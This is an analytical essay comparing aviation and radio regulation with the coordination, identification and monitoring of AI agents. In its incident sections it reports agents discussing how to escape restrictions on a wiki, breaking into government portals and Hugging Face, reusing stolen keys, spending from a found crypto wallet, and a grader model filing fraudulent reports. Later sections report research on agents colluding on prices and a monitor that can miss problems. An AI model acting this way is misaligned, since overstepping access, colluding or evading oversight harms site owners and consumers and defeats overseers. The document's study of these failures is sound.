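What an agent should do when the coordinator stops answering depends on its task.

| What the agent is doing | Default when the coordinator is silent |
|---|---|
| Reading code or writing a draft | Continue, but submit nothing |
| Running tests | Finish the current set, then free the server |
| Waiting to merge a change | Keep waiting |
| Waiting for the bank to confirm a payment | Ask the bank what happened; don't pay again |
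| Moving customer records | Finish or reverse the move, as agreed beforehand |
| Keeping a live website running | Keep the last safe settings and alert a person |

Agents also need to know which protections are working. At Zurich, the controller's screen did not show that the visual conflict alert was off. An agent that wrongly believes a monitor is checking its payments could take risks it would otherwise avoid.

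### Why halting is not always safe

Suppose an agent is moving $500 from a customer's old account to a new one. It has taken the money out of the old account when it receives an order to stop. If it halts immediately, the $500 is missing from both accounts.

If both accounts are in the same database, the database can treat the two steps as one transaction and either complete both or cancel both, so the agent can halt at any time. This is harder when the accounts are at different companies. A common method, *two-phase commit*, uses a coordinator, which first sends both databases a request to prepare. Each database locks its account and confirms that it can complete its step. The coordinator then signals both to go ahead.

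If the coordinator fails after both databases have confirmed, neither can safely proceed or cancel by itself, because the other may already have received a different order. Both accounts may stay locked until the coordinator recovers, leaving the customer's money safe but unusable. A backup coordinator can finish the job only if it has an up-to-date record of what the first one decided.

Some actions can't be part of such a transaction, because nobody can cancel a sent email or take back goods that a customer has used. The agent should therefore leave the irreversible step until last. It can then undo its work if it stops before that step, and has little left to finish if it stops afterwards.

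An order to stop should specify whether the agent must halt at once, continue to the next safe point or reverse what it has done. An agent flooding a server should halt at once. One halfway through moving customer records should usually continue to the next safe point. But if the records are going to the wrong company, the agent should halt at once, even if that leaves both databases incomplete.

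## Identification, monitoring and penalties

A coordinator can't block one company's agents, or bill the company for damage, without knowing which agents belong to it. Aviation and radio regulators keep records that link most lawful aircraft and transmitters to a person or company. Investigators need these records to identify an operator when they have only a radar track or a burst of radio noise.

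### From a radar track to an owner

US aircraft carry a registration mark that starts with N, so if a small plane flies dangerously low over a town, anyone who reads the mark can look up the owner in the FAA's register. The plane also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches an approved design and is fit to fly. The pilot needs a certificate for that kind of flying, and the owner must get the FAA's approval before fitting a different type of engine.

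In flight, a plane's transponder sends a code unique to that aircraft. ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts the code with the plane's GPS position about once a second, so a recording shows where the plane went and the aircraft register shows who owns it.

People on the ground can't read a registration mark on a small drone, so the FAA requires most registered drones to broadcast *Remote ID*. This short-range radio message contains a serial number or temporary session number, the drone's position and speed, and the location of its controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby with the right phone app can receive the message, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. The proposed rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight would also require Remote ID, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

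### From a signal to a transmitter

Radio regulators start with the equipment. A laboratory tests each new model for power and stray emissions, and an approved device carries a number that identifies its model and manufacturer. The number on a Wi-Fi router doesn't identify the person using the router. Licensed stations also identify themselves on air with a call sign. Amateur operators, for example, must give theirs at least every ten minutes during a conversation.

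Illegal transmitters seldom give a call sign, so investigators measure the direction a signal comes from. If the signal comes from due north at one receiver and from due north-west at another 3 kilometres to the east, the transmitter is 3 kilometres north of the first receiver.

In 2013, a mobile company near Tampa, Florida, complained of interference at its towers during the morning and evening commutes. FCC agents traced it to a driver who carried a jammer to stop other motorists from talking on the phone. When sheriff's deputies pulled him over, the jammer disrupted their radios too. The FCC fined him $48,000. Investigators could find him without any records because a radio signal can be traced to its source. An AI agent's request is harder to trace because it reveals only an internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers.

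### Comparing conduct with the plan

*Conformance monitoring* compares what an aircraft does with what its operator said it would do. For drones, it covers the warnings suppliers send when a drone leaves its boxes and the longer-term check on how often each operator's drones stray.

Suppose an operator's boxes should contain its drones 95% of the time. In 1,000 flights of ten minutes each, the drones may spend up to a total of 500 minutes outside. If they spend 900 minutes outside, the operator needs to draw larger boxes or fly more accurately.

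*It works! Lessons from GUTMA's Harmonized Skies 2024*, by Babiarz, Boekholt and colleagues, describes how this fits into the shared-airspace scheme around Dallas. Service suppliers present access tokens when they exchange data, and the FAA monitors operations live and analyses them later. Babiarz and colleagues conclude that the system works well, though they write on behalf of industry bodies that helped to build it.

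A similar check already runs on some AI agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The software can stop the conversation if the agent seems to have misread its instructions. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not hold each action for review, so a payment could go out before the monitor flags it.

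It is harder to judge whether an agent has followed its instructions than whether a drone has stayed inside its assigned airspace, because instructions are often open to interpretation. For the three companies that share a payments library, checking an agent's actions against its filed plan would be easier if the plan listed every function the agent will edit and every server it will contact. If one company's agents strayed from their plans in 80 of 1,000 tasks and the others' in 10, the maintainers would know which company's plans to distrust, even if the repository had blocked every stray edit.

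### Penalties and confidential reports

The FAA can fine a drone operator up to $75,000 per violation under a 2024 law, and it can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. For a professional pilot, losing the certificate may be worse than the fine. A company can easily replace an agent's identification number, so revoking the number is not a penalty unless the company faces consequences. The maintainers could reduce the company's quota on the test server or make it pay for repairs.

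Penalties also give people a reason not to report mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they can trust it with a confession more easily than they could trust the FAA. The reports can't show how common an error is, because reporting is voluntary, but they can reveal a hazard before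 it causes a death.

Companies that run agents have the same reason to stay silent. If one finds that its agent almost paid 400 suppliers twice, announcing it would embarrass the company and help its competitors. A neutral body could publish the cause without naming the company, so other companies could check their agents for the same fault.

### Giving priority to aircraft that broadcast

The proposed US drone rules use right of way to encourage crewed aircraft to identify themselves. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that drones flying under Part 108 would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft. But a drone would have to give way to a crewed aircraft that is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, or that is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to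 give way to any crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas.

The FAA considered making all crewed aircraft below 500 feet broadcast their position but decided that this would cost pilots too much, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* by AOPA, the main association of US private pilots. The agency instead planned to set requirements for a cheap portable device, so that pilots could choose between buying one and giving way to drones. Drone operators would save money too, because a receiver for broadcasts is much simpler than cameras or radar that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting.

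More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right-of-way proposal. The most serious objection is that pilots can't give way to something they can't see. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists the ban on ADS-B Out for drones among the complaints. Suppose a plane and a drone approach each other at a combined 80 metres a second, and the pilot first spots the drone 400 metres ahead. The pilot has five seconds before they meet, and TCAS allows that long for a pilot's reaction alone.

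More than 17,000 aircraft in the United States have no electrical system, so their pilots can't easily make them broadcast. In January 2026, the FAA asked whether any suitable portable devices were on sale yet.

In its formal comments, AOPA (2025) argued that drones should carry equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft, and that right of way should continue to depend on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre. It also signed a joint objection with nine other groups, including balloonists, parachutists and aerial firefighters (AOPA, 2025). The NBAA, which represents business aviation, pointed out that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could avoid them all and the right-of-way rules wouldn't need to change.

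Drone companies disagree as well. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Amazon wants all Part 108 drones to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, partly because the same equipment helps drones avoid birds and kites. Wing opposes this requirement because the equipment adds weight and complexity.

Giving priority to those who make themselves visible is reasonable when doing so takes little money or effort and those who lose priority can still give way safely. The FAA's proposal meets neither condition for a balloonist, but a test server could easily meet both. It could serve identified agents first and make anonymous ones wait, which would delay their work without endangering anyone. The bank should apply this rule only where it expects agents, so that customers don't lose their place for lacking an agent's credentials.

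### Identity schemes for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes counterparts to much of aviation's paperwork. *Identity binding* verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, as registration links an owner to an aircraft. *Certification* lets others check claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. An *agent ID* is a number for one running copy of an agent, which has its own user and memory. The ID can also point to the other records. Each copy needs its own number because thousands of customers may use the same model with different instructions.

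Certification is only useful if the certifier is reliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal.

Several simpler schemes are already in use. Access tokens let an agent use a customer's account at one service without the customer's password. They don't help two services discover that the same agent has harmed both, and they don't link a helper to the agent that started it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that standards groups mostly treat agents as *workloads* (running programs) rather than users. Each workload gets a certificate with a name that shows which organisation runs it. A draft standard also ties the agent to its human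 or corporate owner.

Signed web requests work between companies that have no prior arrangement:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website.
2. Its agent uses the private key to sign each request, including the destination and an expiry time.
3. The receiving server fetches the published key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid and still current, the server knows which operator's key signed the request and can apply its rules for that operator.

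OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and the network company Cloudflare checks such signatures for the websites it protects. The signature doesn't show whether the request is harmless or which user asked for it.

| Scheme | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | Which account an agent may use at one service | In wide use |
| Workload certificates | Which organisation runs a program | In use within companies; drafts adapt them to agents |
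| Signed web requests | Whose key signed a request | In use by some agents and websites |
| Company registries | Which agents a company has approved | On sale from vendors such as Microsoft |
| Agent IDs recognised everywhere | Which running copy acted, and for whom | Proposed |
| Proof that an agent's code is unchanged | Whether the certified program is still running | Prototype |

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them and control what they may do. No public register yet covers all companies' agents the way the FAA's register covers aircraft.

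### OpenAI's published cases

In September 2026, outside researchers reported that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used it to share information and discuss how to escape their restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how the researchers linked the posts to OpenAI, partly through visits from its web-fetching service and internet addresses associated with the company. OpenAI then confirmed its role and admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

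On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports. By mid-October there were 19 reports, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to complete a test, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds. A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports.

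Monitoring fails if nobody acts on its alerts. In June, a security tool detected OpenAI agents using an improvised message board to move through a network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The breach of an Australian government portal shows that a warning can be slow to arrive even after the developer knows what happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline.

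| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
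| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards. It seems that nothing in its requests alerted the portal's staff that it belonged to OpenAI.

### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for large developers.

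OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposed no patient records may not qualify. The European Union's code of practice has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages is not obviously either.

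The state laws also require reports to governments, which may not help the owner of the affected website in time. They apply to companies that develop large models, not to a firm that runs ten agents on someone else's model. Requiring operators to warn anyone their agents have harmed would fill both gaps.

Outsiders also need evidence to check a company's account. US congressman Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents and complained in a second letter that the company had failed to release them (Casar, 2026). After an air accident, government investigators can recover the flight recorders and read the data themselves.

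### Copied credentials

OpenAI's agents also searched the web for other people's exposed keys and used them to take data from an FBI crime-statistics site, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026). A server that accepts a copied key will record the wrong user. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) calls this a basic weakness of keys, which do not prove who is operating an agent or that its code is unchanged.

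Aircraft have the same weakness, because ordinary ADS-B messages carry no signature and anyone with the right equipment could broadcast another aircraft's code. Controllers can compare the broadcast with radar, which measures the aircraft's position independently. A server has no radar, but it can require signed requests instead of accepting a key alone. If each company's gateway holds the private key and signs its agents' requests, an agent has no key to leak, and a copied request soon expires. An agent that misuses the gateway could still get valid signatures, but only in its own company's name.

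### Agents that start other agents

Suppose a lead agent starts 20 helpers and each helper starts 20 more, for a total of 421 agents. If one of them floods the bank's interface, its identification number is useless unless the bank can trace it to the company.

A chain of signed permissions can connect each agent to its company. The company lets the lead agent edit two folders until 18:00, the lead lets a helper edit one of them until 17:00, and the helper lets one of its own helpers edit a single file until 16:30. The last agent presents all three permissions, and the repository rejects any edit the narrowest one doesn't allow. Every agent's use then counts towards the company's quota.

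The chain breaks if an agent can open a new account on its own, for example by signing up for a free service with a new email address. Chan and colleagues suggest linking helpers' activities to the original agent through its ID, but this works only at services that ask for an ID.

### Changes after certification

Aircraft designs change slowly enough for regulators to approve each important change. An agent can change overnight if the provider updates its model, and its operator can rewrite its instructions in a minute. *Binding Agent ID* proposes to treat the program as the agent's identity. In this scheme, which exists as a prototype, a cryptographic proof would show that the certified code had produced an action, and would fail if other code had been substituted.

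This would catch a swapped program but not a harmful instruction to an unchanged one. *AI Identity* notes that an agent can act differently on different occasions when given the same prompt. And if testing takes two weeks while the operator changes the agent every week, the certificate will always describe an old version. Certifying limits that the gateway enforces, such as a ban on payments above $500, would be more useful because those limits still hold when the model changes.

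### Operators beyond reach

Under the 1944 convention that set up ICAO, each country must make sure that aircraft on its register obey the local rules wherever they are. AI agents have no such arrangement, and someone could run a freely available model on a rented machine under a false name.

Radio law offers a partial remedy. A 2020 US law allows fines of up to $100,000 a day for pirate broadcasting and also covers property owners who knowingly let pirates use their buildings. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of the property owner is the cloud company that rents out the machine the agent runs on. The company usually has the customer's payment details and can switch the machine off, wherever the customer lives.

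The payments library's owners can protect themselves more directly by requiring a deposit from each company before its agents may connect. They could then recover some of the cost of any damage without going to a foreign court. The owners of a public website can't require a deposit from every visitor, so they may have to limit anonymous requests and keep sensitive data where those requests can't reach it.

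### Privacy and the cost to small operators

Remote ID lets strangers see where a drone's pilot is standing. *APA Comments* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, raises the concern that more drones would mean more surveillance of the people below. Identification helps those people find out who is watching them, but it could also help someone follow or threaten a pilot. The FAA has asked whether portable devices for crewed aircraft could provide anonymity.

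Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs could lead attackers to valuable targets and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The three companies could give each agent a new number every day and let a neutral party keep the list. The bank could then report that agent 4187 had flooded its interface, but competitors couldn't track that agent's work from week to week.

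Software can sign a request in well under a second at almost no cost, so a small firm can afford it. Certification costs small firms more per agent because much of its cost is fixed. If an audit costs $20,000, a company with 1,000 agents pays $20 per agent, while one with ten pays $2,000. The library's owners could require signatures from everyone and audits only from companies whose agents can release code to customers or move money. A small firm whose agents only fix spelling mistakes in the documentation would then need a key and a contact address, but not an audit.

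## Assumptions that hold for aircraft and radios but not for AI agents

Air traffic control and spectrum licensing depend on facts that regulators did not have to create. An aircraft is in one place at a time, its pilot wants to avoid collisions, and an airline has to buy each additional aircraft. Most of this is not true of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents into three kinds: miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Air traffic rules deal mostly with miscoordination, while radio rules also address a good deal of conflict. In both fields, collusion matters mainly when a regulator auctions licences.

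### Conflicts that a computer can detect

A coordinator can calculate whether two flight plans overlap, or whether a base station's signal is too strong at a receiver, without knowing why the aircraft is flying or what the radio is transmitting. But harm between AI agents often depends on what their actions mean. For example, the payments library's change from dollars to cents caused harm only because another program expected dollars.

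Researchers can measure such harm if they write down in advance what the agents should achieve. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents jobs such as dividing up software tasks and transferring hospital patients. A formula scored every combination of choices, so the researchers could calculate how far a team fell short of the best result and whether two agents had gained at the others' expense. Companies that share a repository have no such formula and might not agree on one, because the change one company needs most may delay another's release.

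Reading agents' messages is a poor way to detect collusion. Nakamura and colleagues had a model rate the agents' conversations for signs of collusion, and across 19 models the ratings had a slightly negative correlation with what the agents gained. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose innocent actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

Meaning can also change as it passes between agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could at first answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it answered fewer than 60% correctly. Current models would probably lose less. Still, engineers can calculate how a radio signal weakens with distance, but nobody has a comparable formula for how an instruction changes as it passes through eight agents.

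Air traffic control and spectrum regulation are less objective than this objection implies, because both rely on easily measured proxies for harm, such as controllers' 5-mile minimum separation between aircraft and the proposed harm claim threshold for radio. Designers can choose similar proxies for agents, such as requests per minute or failed tests, but these would be less reliable. A distant transmitter that stays below a well-chosen signal limit can't drown out a decent receiver, whereas an agent can pass every published test and still break something that nobody thought to test.

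### Users who want to avoid one another

Pilots have little reason to misreport their height, because doing so endangers them as much as anyone else, but an AI agent may gain by misreporting its plans or delaying a rival. Hammond and colleagues describe trading software, trained only to maximise profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about the market.

Aviation and radio have had users like this too. When airlines hid cancellations, the FAA changed the rules so that they benefited from reporting them honestly. Imperfect detection can also help. In another trading study that Hammond and colleagues cite, software that placed deceptive orders learned to evade increasingly good detectors, but disguising the orders made them less effective at deceiving.

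Collusion is harder to fit into the comparison. A coordinator looks for users who get in each other's way, and colluding agents don't.

### Experiments on price collusion

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $14 that day, and both charge the competitive price from then on. If a seller values tomorrow's money at δ times today's, staying at the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so a less patient seller will undercut. A seller that can't see its rival's prices doesn't know when to retaliate.

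Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents that ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers varied how far ahead the agents had to plan and how much they knew about their rivals' past prices.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
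|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

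Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

The number of sellers may matter less in other markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines a more competitive market, in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. In this market, most conventional pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost, but in one run, four language-model agents settled at the highest price allowed.

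The information available to the agents made a large difference. When they set a price every round from a full history that included their rivals' prices, consumers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When they saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, consumers kept 95%. In a gentler market, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each cut the excess price by roughly half. Hiding prices doesn't reliably keep prices down, though. In a run that paired agents with different set-ups, one that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Bichler and colleagues warn that regulators need the full sequence of prices, because an average price doesn't show how it came about.

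This is awkward for a coordinator, because drone suppliers avoid conflicts by sharing information. The three companies' shared record should show who is editing a function but does not need to show what each company bids for a test slot.

Evidence from real markets gives some support to these experiments. Pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adopting it raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only when all the local competitors used such software. These programs were much simpler than today's agents.

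Penalties seem to work better than instructions. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tested three remedies on agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a competitor that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. The evidence is preliminary, but it supports regulating agents through their incentives, as the FAA did with airlines.

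Some agents on a team may also favour each other over their teammates. When Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, the pair gained an advantage over their teammates with 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and the pair were equally likely to gain or lose, they would gain with 11 or more models about a third of the time. When the pair were told to maximise their joint reward, they gained with 15 models. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion.

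### Experiments on shared resources

Although agents can collude, they often cooperate too little when they share a limited resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) has four copies of a model play households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Together, the households need 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each night. It holds up to K = 60 kilowatt-hours and refills by rS(1 − S/K) each round, where S is the amount stored and r is the refill rate. It refills fastest when half full, by rK/4 a round.

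The main comparison varied only r, which sets how fast the reserve can refill. When the reserve could regain at most 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours a round, agents from all three model families kept it healthy. When the maximum was 10 or 9.17, all three drained it. In the hardest case, the agents' requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 21% more than the reserve could regain at its fastest, and it fell below half of its usable capacity within five to seven rounds.

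The households could have saved the reserve by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Selfishness alone doesn't explain why they didn't. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish households would have preserved the reserve if they valued the next round's supply at 95% of the current round's, but not at 90%. The agents acted as if they were impatient, although they had been told to keep their own supply going for the whole run. They couldn't talk to one another or see who had taken what.

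Larger groups make restraint harder. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write 9,216 strategies for three games, half under a selfish instruction and half under a cooperative one. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned others more. The table shows the total the users eventually achieved, scaled from the worst outcome (0%) to the best possible (100%).

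| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a fund that benefits everyone | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing enough to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In a group of four, chance sometimes brings together only cooperative agents, and others imitate their success. This almost never happens in a group of 64, where a selfish agent nearly always has others to exploit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar problem with a shared pool of credits for an online interface, where agents that limit their use soon lose out to those that don't. Users could therefore prefer a greedy agent to a developer's considerate one.

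Letting the agents govern themselves doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) put five agents in charge of a fishery and let them write rules as short programs, vote on those rules and enforce penalties. In the harshest version, where the fishery could not support all five, the agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted them down.

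Most of these experiments had no outside coordinator, so they are a better argument for having one than against it. A server that enforces quotas doesn't depend on anyone's restraint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's finding that human communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring and gradually rising penalties.

### Failures that happen separately

An engine fault on one airliner doesn't stop the engines of the aircraft behind it, but many AI agents run on the same model, so a single flaw can affect them all. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.001 chance of failing in any hour. On average, one agent fails per hour, whether the failures are independent or come from a shared flaw that stops every agent at once. With independent failures, it is rare for more than a few agents to fail in the same hour, whereas the shared flaw stops all 1,000 about once every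 1,000 hours.

| In any one hour | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than five fail | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Five spare agents would be enough in all but about six hours in 10,000 if failures were independent. If a shared flaw caused the failures, all 1,000 agents would stop together once every six weeks on average, along with any spares that run on the same model. Real failures are likely to be a mixture, but even if only a tenth of each agent's risk came from a shared flaw, the whole fleet would stop about once every 14 months.

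Using several models helps less than it would if they made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. That pair was extreme, but agreement was generally substantial, and it was stronger between more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this, since two good models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

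*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken majority voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often didn't choose it. A panel of AI models that approved code changes could likewise do worse than its best member.

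Failures can also spread. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one doctored image took over a simulated network of up to a million agents as they passed it on in ordinary exchanges. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it reaches a million in 20 steps.

Aviation systems can share flaws too. A single flight plan once stopped both of Britain's flight planning computers. For AI agents, Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. If an operator updates 10 of its 1,000 agents first, a fatal flaw in the update stops only those 10. Judging by Keppo and colleagues' results, using a variety of models might also weaken collusion, though mixing large and small models would not be enough.

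Similarity has some advantages. A developer that finds a flaw can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots. Copies may also cooperate more easily. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, and so has a reason to cooperate even if the two never meet again.

### Newcomers that take time to arrive

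An airline that wants another aircraft has to order it and find a crew, which gives air traffic managers time to prepare, but an operator can start another copy of an AI agent in seconds. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. In a town with 50 restaurants of 20 tables each, 20 such assistants would fill all 1,000 tables for just 20 parties.

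Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went down because AI companies' programs were competing to download their contents. Their experiments suggest that arrangements that work for four agents may fail for 64, and an operator can go from four to 64 before anyone has reviewed the rules.

Radio has also become crowded suddenly, as it did in 1926 and during the Citizens Band boom. Running an agent costs money, even if copying it is free. If each operator has a quota, total use is limited by the number of operators, and new companies take longer to set up than new agents. An operator could still get around the quota by using false identities.

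Slowing down entry with a deposit or an audit can keep out a flood of agents, but it may also keep out one that would have undercut a cartel. In Garra's experiment, a new competitor lowered prices more than either a warning or damages did.

### Authorities with a territory

A transmitter on land is always in some country, and an aircraft has to land in one, so a national regulator can usually reach the operator eventually. An agent may belong to a French company, run an American model on a server in Ireland and damage a database in Japan. Each government then has authority over only part of the chain. Hammond and colleagues say that the law on agents' contracts and on liability for harm that agents cause is underdeveloped, and that some forms of collusion between AI systems may not be illegal at present.

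In practice, private companies, such as cloud providers and the owners of code repositories, set most of the rules that agents encounter, and they can refuse requests from any country. A few companies also supply the models behind many agents, so a rule they adopted would apply to users in many countries. It would not bind someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machine.

Unlike the FAA, which doesn't run an airline, a private coordinator may also compete with the users it coordinates. If the company hosting the payments library sold its own coding agents, it could move them up the queue for the test server and study everyone else's plans.

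Governments solved a similar cross-border problem by founding ICAO under a treaty that each had a reason to sign, because each wanted its aircraft to be able to land in other countries. Countries whose companies want foreign websites to accept their agents have a similar reason to agree on common rules, but a treaty on agents would also have to cover the private systems they run on.

### Agreements without a broker

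Another response is to let agents make binding agreements directly, without a coordinator. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is pursuing this idea and sets out its plan in *Scaling Trust* (2026). Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), an interview with the programme's director, calls it "unbrokered" coordination. Today, two people's agents would probably deal with each other through a platform that controls identities, rules and fees. ARIA worries that such platforms will become more powerful and see everything that passes through them. It wants agents to find one another, negotiate and verify promises by themselves.

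To do this, an agent would work out what its user wants and will not allow, negotiate terms with the other agent, choose or design a secure procedure for carrying them out, and report back with evidence that everyone kept to the terms. Two kinds of technology could supply that evidence. *Programmable cryptography* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and prove that it did the calculation correctly. *Secure hardware* runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter.

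This could solve a problem that the shared record for the payments library left open. Two companies want to know whether their planned changes conflict, but neither wants to reveal its plans. They could proceed like this:

1. Both companies inspect a small program that compares two plans and answers only "conflict" or "no conflict".
2. A secure chip loads the program and proves to both that it is running that exact version.
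3. Each company sends its plan in encrypted form, which only the program can read.
4. The program gives its answer and erases the plans.

Neither company has to trust the other or a broker. But a company could submit hundreds of invented plans, each changing one function, and work out from the answers which functions its competitor was changing. The companies would need to agree on a limit on how many plans each could submit.

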